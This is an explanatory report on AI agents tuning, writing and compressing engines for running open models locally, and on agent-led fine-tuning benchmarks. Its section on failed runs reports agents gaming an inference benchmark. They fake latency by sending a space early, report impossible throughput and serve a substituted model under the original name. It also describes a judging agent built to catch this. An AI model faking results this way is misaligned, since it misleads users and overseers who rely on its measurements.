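| Scenario | Prompt | Answer | Requests at once | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1 | Time to the first token |
| Decode | 1,024 | 8,192 | 1 | Time per later token |
| Throughput | 1,024 | 1,024 | Up to 64 | Requests completed per second |
| Balanced | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4 | Geometric mean of all three |

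The score is the speedup over a plain PyTorch server, which took 840 milliseconds to produce the first token in the prefill scenario and 41 milliseconds per token in the decode scenario.

Two checks rule out worthless speedups. The first requires the tuned server's accuracy to be at least 95% of the baseline's on 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This catches severe damage to the model but would probably miss damage to tool calling, which 2-bit storage broke in Woods's laptop experiment.

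The second is an integrity gate, in which a judging agent reads the transcript, logs and start-up script, looking for tricks such as prepared answers, a substituted model or calls to an outside service. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the contestants. GPT-5.4 judged every run again and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). People also checked 50 runs and found no false accusations and one missed violation.

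A run that fails either gate, or ends without a working server, scores 1, the same as the baseline. The researchers tested 15 agent configurations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus one open-weight model, GLM-5. They ran each configuration three times on every scenario in April 2026, for a total of 180 runs.

### Agents against automated search

The researchers also ran parameter search, which needs no language model. A script picks a combination of settings from a list, starts the engine, times it, and repeats the process for two hours. Random search ignores earlier timings, while SMAC, a standard optimization program, uses them to choose the next combination. The list came from the engines' documentation, which the agents could also read.

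| Method | Overall | Prefill | Decode | Throughput | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search on vLLM | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |
| Random search on vLLM | 10.20 | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| vLLM's default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |

The overall figure is the geometric mean of the results from the four scenarios. The best agent doubled the result of vLLM's defaults but did much worse than a script that picked settings at random. Eight of the 15 agent configurations did worse overall than the defaults, partly because their failed runs counted as 1.

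The agents did worst on throughput, where every agent's average was below that of vLLM's default settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 12 of its runs, so failed runs didn't lower its average. Its settings made vLLM slower under heavy load than the defaults did. Search on vLLM didn't beat the defaults on throughput either.

The larger throughput gains came from changing the engine. Random search on TGI, an engine from Hugging Face, reached a throughput speedup of 89.00, but the agents used vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs. When the researchers required GPT-5.4 to use TGI, its throughput speedup rose from 25.84 to 61.38.

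The agents had to build a server from nothing, while the search only had to adjust one. To test how much this mattered, the researchers gave two agents a working, untuned vLLM server at the start. Claude Opus 4.7 then passed 11 of its 12 runs instead of five. Its results work out to an overall speedup of about 7.8, up from 2.25 but still far below 11.53. GPT-5.4 passed all 12, but its speedup in the throughput scenario was only 27.41. If the server it received performed like vLLM's defaults, it would have done better there by changing nothing.

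Newer models had barely narrowed the gap by June 2026. That month, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed scores for 22 models, the highest of which was 8.74, for Claude Fable 5.

### Why the agents lost

The agents could name the right techniques. Speculative decoding appears in 84% of the transcripts and prefix caching in 74%. Quantization appears in 96% and chunked prefill in 97%, although the prompt had suggested both. When the researchers removed the prompt's list of suggestions, GPT-5.4's overall speedup fell from 5.08x to 2.62x. In most of these runs, the agent never tried to quantize the weights because it confused this with storing the cache in fewer bits.

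The agents tested very little of what they named. In two hours, the median run launched vLLM with one distinct set of non-default options. About 31% of runs tried no non-default options, and only 2% tried three or more sets. Agents kept the same options in 81% of server restarts, which suggests that they were recovering from crashes.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a working server after 28 minutes. It tried two more options, ran out of memory on a restart, and spent roughly the last 90 minutes checking that the server was up and restating its plan. It reasoned that further changes might break the server. That caution had some basis, but an agent can save a working start-up script before experimenting and restore it if something breaks. The researchers saw no clear case of an agent doing this among the 63 unsuccessful runs.

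Other agents lost a good server by continuing to change it. In the balanced scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 stored the weights and cache at 8 bits, then stopped recording and replaying kernel launches, then undid both 8-bit settings together. It didn't complete a full measurement between these changes, so it couldn't tell what each one did. The last restart crashed, and the run scored 1.

To see how much this lowered scores, the researchers rescored every run by the best valid server the agent had measured at any point. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 3.89 to 7.77. Taking the best agent in each scenario gives 12.34, and the researchers conclude that agents have the ability to match search but lack the discipline. But that figure comes from choosing the best of 15 agents separately for each of four scenarios, and a user normally runs one agent. The score of the best single agent, again Claude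 Sonnet 4.6, rose only from 8.08 to 9.44, still below random search. Poor record-keeping explains some of the gap, and narrow exploration probably explains most of the rest.

Two agents did better when the researchers told them to measure a baseline, change one setting at a time, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 2.25 to 8.61, while GPT-5.4 only went from 5.08 to 5.51. More time didn't help Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight.

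The agents were free to write their own search script. Asking a closed model to write that script and then letting it run looks like the better use of the model, though the benchmark didn't test this. It would also be cheaper, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's calls added about $17 per run, while two hours on an H100 cost about $4 at the researchers' price of $1.99 an hour.

### Failed runs and cheating

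Of the 180 runs, 117 (65.0%) passed both gates. Another 34 (18.9%) failed the accuracy test or didn't finish it, and 18 (10.0%) ended without a usable server. The judge flagged the remaining 11 (6.1%) for cheating.

One flagged server, written by GPT-5.3 Codex, reported 118 million tokens per second, which is physically impossible for this model on an H100. It passed the accuracy gate with 122 correct answers, the minimum required. In two other runs, the server sent the user a space before the model started processing the prompt. The timer counted the space as the first token and recorded a latency of less than 3 milliseconds. The real answer came later, so accuracy was unaffected.

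Some violations would matter less outside a benchmark. Without the list of suggestions, the judge flagged six of Claude Opus 4.7's 12 runs, many of them for downloading a ready-made 8-bit copy of Mistral and serving it under the original name. People who run models at home routinely download compressed copies. Faked timings would still mislead users, because someone who trusts the agent's measurements would keep a change that does nothing.

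### From the H100 to a personal computer

These speedups are a poor guide to what a laptop would gain. Mistral's weights take up about 14 GB at 16 bits and fit easily in the H100's 80 GB, so the agents faced little of the memory shortage that shapes most choices on a personal computer. The agents also tuned vLLM, while many people with a single consumer machine use llama.cpp.

Decode on the H100 has unusual room for improvement. vLLM's default settings took about 18 milliseconds per token, although the chip's memory could deliver the weights in just over 4. The defaults therefore reached about a quarter of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, close to Chen's result on the same chip. Chen's tests on the L4 showed that cutting launch overhead helps much less when memory is slower.

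The prefill and decode scenarios are the closest match for a person working alone. Their geometric mean is about 1.7 for vLLM's defaults, 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.2 for SMAC. Search with SMAC still scores higher than the agent, but the agent's lead over the defaults is larger here than in the overall score.

Even switching to another data-centre chip changed the results a lot. On Nvidia's older A100, GPT-5.4's prefill speedup fell from 3.53x to 1.22x and its throughput speedup from 25.84x to 8.39x, and it passed seven runs instead of ten. The agents' tendency to test few configurations seems more likely to carry over to a laptop than any particular speedup.

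*Asking Claude to Help Me Replace Claude* describes how one user, zachoverzero, tuned llama.cpp with Claude's help on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Decode speed for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, rose from about 30–50 tokens per second to 150–200. These figures are rough ranges from a single user, with no repeated trials, and Claude wrote the post.

The user had been waiting up to two minutes for answers to begin. llama.cpp had divided its cache into four slots, and a follow-up question could land in a slot that didn't hold the conversation, so the engine had to process the whole text again. The `-cmoe` option was also keeping the model's experts in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card. This made room for a context of a million tokens, but the user's conversations averaged under 30,000. The fix was to cut the context to 262,144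 tokens, use one slot and put the experts back on the card, which filled 22.8 of its 24 GB.

Most of the gain came from undoing a mistake, the `-cmoe` flag, which the user had probably added months earlier. Someone who had started with llama.cpp's defaults might have gained much less. It's also unclear how much of the diagnosis was Claude's, because the post credits the collaboration as a whole.

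The tuned setup still ran well below the speed limit set by memory bandwidth. zachoverzero estimates that each token requires reading about 1.5 GB of weights, and the card's memory delivers 1,008 GB/s, so the limit is about 670 tokens per second before counting the cache. The post doesn't describe a systematic search of the remaining settings.

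## Writing an engine for one model and fitting it into a laptop

Settings can only choose among the methods that an engine already contains. A general engine such as llama.cpp or MLX-LM, Apple's framework for running language models on its own chips, has to support many model designs, so its developers build it from separate operations that any model can combine. Each operation typically writes its result to memory for the next one to read. In an engine for a single model, the order of the operations and the size of every matrix are fixed, so the programmer can merge neighbouring operations, keep intermediate results inside the chip, and store the weights in the order the chip will read them.

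The AI search company Perplexity released one such engine, Lily, in September 2026. It runs only Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on Apple's chips. Perplexity stored the model at 4 bits, which cut it from about 70 GB to 19.4 GB. However, a chip has to expand 4-bit weights before it can multiply with them. Shivam explains that an engine usually writes the expanded weights back to memory before multiplying, while Lily expands each small piece inside the chip as it is needed. Perplexity says this change alone made prefill up to 77.4% faster in one test.

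In Perplexity's tests on an M5 Max, Lily was up to 1.23 times as fast as MLX-LM in prefill and 1.32 times as fast in decode. These gains are smaller than the 77.4% figure, which therefore probably compares Lily with an earlier version of itself. The comparison with MLX-LM is more useful for choosing an engine, and it roughly agrees with BaseRT's results. *Best-in-Class LLM Inference on Apple Silicon via Native Metal* reports that BaseRT is up to 1.35 times as fast as Apple's MLX in decode. Both comparisons come from the developers of the faster engine.

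It is unclear whether AI wrote any of Lily. Open Source For You's *Perplexity Open-Sources Lily Inference Engine* calls Lily's kernels "hand-written", but that may only mean that Perplexity wrote them itself instead of taking them from a library. Lily is evidence that a single-model engine can be faster, but it may not be an example of spillover.

A public challenge on Laguna, a family of open-weight models from Poolside, reportedly produced a much larger speedup of 138.7% in four days. Neither the baseline nor the authorship of the code is established, so this figure can't count as evidence of what AI contributed. If it refers to decode speed and the number of bytes read per token stayed the same, the original code ran at no more than 42% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows (1 ÷ 2.387).

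Initial code this slow would be unsurprising for a new model. When mlx-community published *Laguna XS 2.1 8bit*, a converted copy of one Laguna model, the code to support its design in MLX-LM was still an open pull request. Poolside warns that *Laguna XS 2.1-NVFP4-mlx*, its 4-bit version for Macs, is for testing only. A team that starts from code like this can double the speed with work that would gain little on a mature engine.

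In the past, even a gain of a third was rarely enough reason to write a separate engine. A kernel in llama.cpp can serve hundreds of models, but a single-model engine has to justify the work of writing it before a better model replaces the one it runs. An engine that takes six months to write is wasted work if the model stays attractive for only four, but one that takes a week can be worthwhile even if the model lasts only a few months.

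### How antirez and GPT 5.5 wrote ds4

ds4, short for DwarfStar 4, is the engine that antirez, whose real name is Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The main version of llama.cpp couldn't run the model at the time. In the project's original README, antirez, in *DwarfStar 4*, explains why he thought this one model deserved its own engine. It uses few of its parameters for each token, its reasoning is often much shorter than that of other models, its cache is small, and its weights survive strong compression.

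The README says that GPT 5.5 gave "strong assistance", while people led the ideas, testing and debugging. *DwarfStar*, the later version of the README, adds GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable. Both versions say that people who object to AI-written code should not use the software.

Writing the engine still took a lot of human work. In *A few words on DS4* (2026), antirez says he worked an average of 14 hours a day in the first week, compared with his usual four to six, and that directing GPT 5.5 took skill.

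He gave more detail in July, in *Control the ideas, not the code*. By then ds4 also ran GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, and he says AI wrote the inference code for both models. In his experience, this works only if someone understands how the model computes its answers, chooses a design and knows what speed to aim for. He also checked ds4's output against other engines and found that some of them contained more errors than his. A common fault was doing more work than the model's design requires when computing attention over long texts, which slowed the engine sharply.

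AI now also does part of the testing. Before each release, antirez gives an agent a text file with instructions to act as a quality engineer. The agent reads the changes since the last version, works out what they could have broken, and runs the engine to check. For example, it logs in to two MacBooks to test whether they can still run a model together, and it looks for any loss of speed. People often skip this work because it is tedious, so antirez expects the method to offset some of the lower quality of quickly written AI code.

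Adding support for each new model has taken less human help. V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 needed a lot of steering, and antirez had to read up on how their attention worked. When Laguna S.1 came out in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol added support for it in about two hours without such help. antirez credits a stronger closed model and the examples already in ds4's code. He put the working draft on an experimental branch and hadn't decided whether it was worth merging into the main program.

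ds4 also owes a lot to people who wrote code by hand. Both READMEs say the project wouldn't exist without llama.cpp and GGML, the library of operations underneath it. ds4 doesn't run on GGML, but antirez and GPT 5.5 used llama.cpp's kernels, tests and design as a reference. They copied or adapted some parts directly, including the layouts of the compressed formats, the processor code for calculating with them, and certain kernels. ds4 therefore carries the copyright notice of GGML's authors.

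So the week covers only the time spent building on years of published work. A developer without llama.cpp to consult would have needed longer, even with the same closed model. The code can't easily be contributed back to llama.cpp, which rejects contributions written mostly by AI.

### Fitting 284 billion parameters into 128 GB

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. The space they need depends on how many bits the file uses for each:

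| Bits per weight | Size of the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 568 GB |
| 4 | 142 GB |
| 2 | 71 GB |

DeepSeek published the weights in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the original is far smaller than 568 GB but still too large for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Only a version with about 2 bits per weight leaves room for anything else.

The actual 2-bit file takes up 86.7 GB, according to Pinokio's *[Research] ds4 Models and System Requirements*. (The README's figure of 81 GB appears to be the same size in binary units.) That is an average of 2.44 bits per weight. It is more than 2 because the compressed formats store scaling factors along with the weights, which brings the compressed parts to about 2.25 bits on average, and because antirez compressed only the routed experts this much.

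Routed experts are the ones that the model chooses among for each token. V4 Flash also has shared experts, which process every token, as well as the attention layers and the router that makes the choice. antirez kept most of these at 8 bits. If everything outside the routed experts takes about 8.5 bits per weight including scaling factors, the file size implies that the routed experts hold about 97% of the parameters:

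0.97 × 2.25 + 0.03 × 8.5 ≈ 2.44

Keeping the other 3% at 8 bits adds only about 7 GB, and cutting it to 2 bits as well would put much more of the model's quality at risk. Those shared parts process every token, so an error in them would affect the whole answer, and an error in the router could send tokens to the wrong experts. An error in one routed expert affects only the tokens that reach it.

antirez recommends versions of the file that he made with an importance matrix. To make one, a program runs sample texts through the model and records which inputs to each layer are large. The compression then rounds the weights that meet those inputs more carefully.

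The cache has to share the remaining memory with the operating system. V4 Flash can handle a context of a million tokens, but the cache and related data then take about 26 GB. That is about 26 KB per token, less than half of what Qwen-2.5-7B needs, even though V4 Flash has nearly 40 times as many parameters. By the README's figures, the weights still bring the total to about 107 GB, which antirez considers too much for a 128 GB machine. He suggests contexts of 100,000 to 300,000 tokens instead.

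ds4 can also save the cache to disk. This doesn't make room for longer conversations, because the active one still needs its cache in memory. It saves the time of processing an old conversation again. On an M5 Max laptop, ds4 processes a long prompt at about 460 tokens per second, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take around three and a half minutes to prefill. The saved cache would be a file of roughly 2.6 GB, which a fast laptop drive can load in about a second.

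The saved cache is useful only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, which is hard to ensure with a coding agent. V4 Flash writes its tool calls in DeepSeek's own format, but the agent converts each call to a different format and sends that version back with the next request. If ds4 converted it back with a space in a different place, the texts would no longer match and the engine would have to reprocess everything after that point. ds4 therefore stores the exact text of each tool call under an identifier and puts it back when the agent returns the identifier. Details like this are easier to get right in an engine for one model than in an engine for hundreds.

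On machines with less memory, ds4 can keep as many routed experts in memory as fit and fetch the others from disk, much as Woods's program did. antirez suggests this mode for 64 GB MacBooks, although it slows decoding.

### What ds4's speed and quality figures establish

These are the speeds that *DwarfStar* lists, in tokens per second. The long prompt has about 12,000 tokens.

| Machine | Weights | Short prompt: prefill | Short prompt: decode | Long prompt: prefill | Long prompt: decode |
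|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro M3 Max, 128 GB | 2-bit | 58.5 | 26.7 | 250.1 | 21.5 |
| MacBook Pro M5 Max, 128 GB | 2-bit | 87.3 | 34.3 | 463.4 | 25.9 |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 2-bit | 84.4 | 36.9 | 468.0 | 27.4 |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 4-bit | 79.0 | 35.5 | 448.8 | 26.6 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and some may be out of date, according to the README. But the figures are enough to show that a laptop can run the model at a comfortable reading speed.

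The 2-bit format appears to save memory but add hardly any speed. On the Mac Studio, the 2-bit version decodes only 3% to 4% faster than the 4-bit one, although its routed experts take half the space. Each token uses few of the routed experts but all of the shared parts, which stay at 8 bits, so the compression reduces the data read per token by a much smaller proportion than it reduces the file size.

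The table includes only ds4, so it doesn't show how much faster specialization makes the engine, if at all. The *rapid-mlx* project, a Mac engine that runs many models, reports 31 to 56 tokens per second for V4 Flash on an M3 Ultra, a range that includes ds4's 36.9. The two projects measured speed differently and may have used different compression, so their figures aren't directly comparable. They do show that V4 Flash could run on a Mac without ds4.

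ds4 tried to get more speed from speculative decoding, with limited success. The first version gave at most a slight speedup. A newer one uses a small model from DeepSeek that proposes up to five tokens at a time. It helps most with predictable text such as code and can slow down other text, so antirez left it off by default.

Two laptops can run the 4-bit version together, with half the layers on each. During prefill, the first machine starts on the next part of the prompt while the second finishes the previous part. Two M5 Max MacBooks connected by a fast cable ran prefill 1.38 times as fast as one machine on a 9,421-token prompt and 1.85 times as fast on a 63,819-token prompt. Decode can't overlap this way because each token has to pass through both machines before the next can begin. In a separate test of the same file on one machine and on two, decode was 19.4% slower on two.

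There is much less evidence about quality. The READMEs say that the 2-bit files behave well and call tools reliably, and antirez uses the model for serious work, but neither README gives accuracy scores comparing the 2-bit version with the 4-bit version or the original. Such a comparison would be useful because Woods had trouble with tool calling at 2 bits.

ds4 does include a test of 92 questions. They cover science, specialist knowledge and competition mathematics, and 17 ask the model to find the faulty line in a piece of C or C++ code. antirez uses them to check that a change to the engine hasn't damaged the answers. He warns against treating the result as a benchmark score, and the README doesn't publish one. The test would also be too small to detect a modest loss. For a model that gets about half of 92 questions right, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 5 percentage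 points.

### Letting an agent design the compression

A person designed ds4's compression for one model and judged it mostly by using the compressed model. In *QDA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) from MIT and Nvidia had an agent design the compression, and they measured how much it reduced accuracy. The agent was Claude Code with the closed model Claude Opus 5.5.

The task is to find a good recipe, a list of compression methods to apply in order, with their settings and sample texts. Among the many published methods, GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error, while AWQ scales up the weights that are multiplied by large inputs, so that rounding damages them less. On Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than GPTQ at 4 bits but 12.3 points less accurate at 3 bits, so somebody has to search again for every model and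 size.

Testing each candidate properly would make the search too slow. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens for each answer, and one full evaluation takes 23 to 86 hours of GPU time. Li and colleagues therefore score candidates by how closely their predictions match the original model's. They take texts that the original model wrote and, at each position *t*, compare the probability *p* that the original gives each possible next token *v* with the probability *q* from the compressed model:

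KL = average over *t* of Σ p(v) × log[ p(v) ÷ q(v) ], summed over the tokens v

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. It takes minutes to compute. In a check on 44 pairs of compressed models, the model with the lower divergence was the more accurate one in 82% of pairs. Methods such as GPTQ instead minimize the error of individual layers, and choosing the model with the lower layer error was correct in 73% of pairs.

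In each round of a loop, the agent proposes a recipe, a library of 21 methods builds the compressed model, and a separate program returns the KL score. For a few promising candidates, the agent also has the compressed model write long answers to hard problems. The agent never sees the texts used for scoring or the final test questions, so it can't tune the compression to them. Each search ran for eight hours on eight Nvidia GH200 chips and cost $19 to $75 in calls to Claude.

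The long answers revealed a failure that the KL score did not show. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one change lowered the divergence by 30%, but the compressed model then failed to finish 12 of 191 answers within the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most of the 12 were programming answers in which the model kept repeating debugging steps. In response, the agent trained the scaling factors on long answers written by the compressed model, and the final version beat the best public recipe by 1.3 points.

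Li and colleagues then compared the final models with the best of several published recipes on mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. These are the average scores, in percent, with weights at 4 bits:

| Model | Original (16 bits) | Best public recipe | Fixed recipe | QDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.2 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
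| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.5 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 44.1 |

QDA gains about 0.9 points on average and recovers somewhat less than half of what the best public recipes lose. The fixed recipe takes a pattern that recurred across the agent's searches and applies it to every model without a new search. It achieves a little over a third of QDA's gain, so part of what the agent found can be reused without the agent.

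The average gain is larger in the two harder formats, but most of it comes from one model in each. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results, QDA gains 1.4 points on average, nearly all from a 5.2-point gain on Qwen3.5-9B. With 3-bit weights, it gains 2.2 points on average, and more than two-thirds of the total comes from a 6.1-point gain on the Llama model. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 3 bits, QDA scored 0.2 points below the best public recipe. For nearly all the 3-bit Qwen models, the agent also started from a public compressed model and refined it.

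Every recipe in these tests has to use the same number of bits, so QDA's advantage is better answers from a file of the same size. It runs as fast as ordinary GPTQ, at 105 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on one GH200. ParoQuant, one of the most accurate rivals, runs at 60 because it adds a calculation to every layer.

QDA did produce a smaller file for a larger model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash. Nvidia and Red Hat had both released 4-bit versions of that model. QDA's version was 183.6 GiB, compared with 190.4 for Nvidia's and 184.3 for Red Hat's. It kept 98.3% of the 8-bit model's accuracy, compared with 96.9% for Nvidia's and 96.3% for Red Hat's. The search took about 6.5 hours on 16 chips, and its calls to Claude cost $69.

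Li and colleagues tested how much Claude contributed by replacing the agent with two ordinary search programs that used the same library and the same amount of computing time on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At 4 bits, the agent scored 79.0 and both programs scored 78.9. The agent beat the better program by 1.0 point with 8-bit intermediate results and by 0.2 at 3 bits. An agent that used Nvidia's public compression tools instead of QDA's library did worse than QDA in all three formats and worse than the best public recipe in two, even though it could use the test questions to choose among its candidates.

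Much of the result therefore comes from the library and scoring system that people designed around the agent. These may also explain why the agent at least matched automated search here, although agents had lost to it in *INFERENCEBENCH*. QDA's software records every score, flags differences too small to matter, and keeps to the time budget, so the agent had fewer chances to lose track of its experiments.

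The agent contributed options that weren't available to the search programs. Five of the 12 final recipes in the main tests include code that it wrote. On one model, it found and fixed a mistake in its own rounding code that was preventing the scaling factors from changing during training. On another, it skipped a training step after working out that the smallest possible change to a scaling factor was at least 6%, too large for fine adjustment.

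QDA's files are for data-centre chips and use 3 or 4 bits, so they don't show whether ds4's 2-bit recipe is good. The same scoring method would work for ds4, though. llama.cpp has had a tool for computing the same divergence since January 2024, and a similar test of ds4's 2-bit and 4-bit files would provide the quality figure that ds4's README lacks.

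## Improving an open model's answers by fine-tuning and written instructions

Fine-tuning and written instructions are meant to improve an open model's answers, whereas the goal of compression is only to keep them close to the original model's. A closed model can run the extra training or write instructions for the weaker model to follow.

Fine-tuning often starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add several more questions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Its most common form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. For a prompt *x* with a good answer of *n* tokens, y₁ to yₙ, SFT reduces this quantity:

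loss = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the n tokens

The loss is zero when the model gives every token of the good answer a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. SFT teaches the model both the format and the content of the example answers, and much of what agents have achieved so far comes from teaching the format.

### How an agent trains a model

An agent that post-trains a model chooses the data, writes a training script, runs it, tests the result and decides what to change. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) includes a condensed record of one run. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on an H100 GPU to raise the base version of Google's Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a test of completing short Python functions.

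The agent first tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a public set of programming examples and wrote a supervised fine-tuning script. The script removed any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the HumanEval test, so that the model wouldn't train on the test problems.

The first training run used 203,178 examples, each used twice. After 5 hours and 43 minutes it was 38% complete and needed nine more hours, and then it timed out. The agent had less than four hours left, so it cut the data to 20,000 examples, each used once. The trained model then failed to load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded it from Google's original release. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The whole process took 9 hours and 20 minutes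 and cost $4.62 in calls to Claude.

The agent spent more than half of the time on a run that could never have finished. The progress display would have shown early on that the run needed almost 15 hours. But the agent recovered without help and fixed the missing file as an engineer would have.

Its script used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices. If W is one of those matrices, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner ones:

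W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 131,072 numbers to train. This greatly reduces the memory that training requires. The user can add the product of B and A to W after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

### Hugging Face's training skill

People who don't want to direct each of these steps can give the agent a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that it reads when a task requires them. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models and datasets, presents a skill for training models in *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025). The skill works with Claude Code and with OpenAI's and Google's coding agents.

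In the example, the user asks Claude to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on a named set of programming problems. Claude checks the format of the data, picks a rented machine, fills in a training script, and shows the user the expected time and cost. Once the user agrees, Claude submits the job, reports on its progress when asked, and suggests fixes if the job fails. It can then convert the finished model to 4 bits in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads. The user can run the resulting model on a laptop without having written any code.

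The skill also covers two other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each question, scores them automatically, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

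The example took about 20 minutes on a machine that rents for $0.75 an hour, and Hugging Face puts its cost at about $0.30. These are its estimates for full training runs:

| Parameters | Rented machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Smallest Nvidia T4 | $1–2 |
| 1–3 billion | Larger T4 or small A10G | $5–15 |
| 3–7 billion | Large A10G or A100, using LoRA | $15–40 |
| Over 7 billion | Not suitable | – |

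The same post says near the beginning that the skill can train models of up to 70 billion parameters. The table is the safer guide, since it lists a machine and a price for each size up to 7 billion and rules out anything larger. The 7-billion limit excludes most of the models in the previous sections, such as the 284-billion-parameter one that antirez runs on his Mac.

These costs cover the rented machine but apparently not the calls to Claude. Hugging Face reports no test scores from before and after training, so the example shows that an agent can complete a training job, but not that the model improved. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills*, the page for the plugin that contains the training skill, lists 34,575 installs, but that figure doesn't show how many people trained a model or how many of those models were useful.

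According to Hugging Face, badly formatted data is the most common cause of failed training. Claude can check the format for a fraction of a cent, and a $0.50 trial run may prevent a failed $30 run. Choosing the right data is harder, and in this example the user had already done it.

### What PostTrainBench measured

PostTrainBench leaves that choice to the agent. Each run gives an agent one base model, one target test, an H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent has internet access but gets no starter code, data or settings. It may use any training method but may not train on the test's questions, alter the evaluation script or start from a different model.

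Rank and colleagues used four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. With seven tests, that makes 28 runs per agent, and the researchers repeated the full set three times for the leading agents. The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 ÷ (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the instruction-tuned version that the base model's own developer released. A point therefore counts for more on tests where the developers' post-training gained less. These are the results in percent, averaged over the four models, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the best agent:

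| Test | Weight | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Best agent | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
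| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Overall | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The best agent raised the overall score from 7.5% to 23.2%, less than half of the official models' 51.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%. Scores varied by one to two points between repeats, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

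Official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours and expert teams who can try many times, while an agent had ten hours on one chip. According to the PostTrainBench website, this means the agents' scores and the official scores aren't directly comparable. But the agents also had the advantage of training a new model for every test. Their average therefore covers 28 specialized models, while the official average covers four general-purpose models that each took all seven tests.

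A more informative comparison is with untrained models given a few solved examples in the prompt, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Rank and colleagues found that this raised the base models' overall score to 18.1%. The models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained scored 5.1 points higher. By the published weights, function calling accounts for about 5.5 points of difference, so on the other six tests taken together, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples.

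Much of the agent's training taught the models to state answers in the required form, as their science test results show. The test's questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in that form. Training raised their score to 25.5%, with little sign that they had learned any science. That improvement still accounts for nearly four of the 15.7 points that the agent gained overall.

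Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing such formatting problems. Going much further probably requires reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods. The agents rarely tried any of these. All of them relied on SFT, and only Claude models followed it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents mostly worked on the data and settings instead, and Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions of its training script for each task.

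Many agents also stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two to three hours of the ten available. More time helped up to a point. One hour of work gave overall scores of about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

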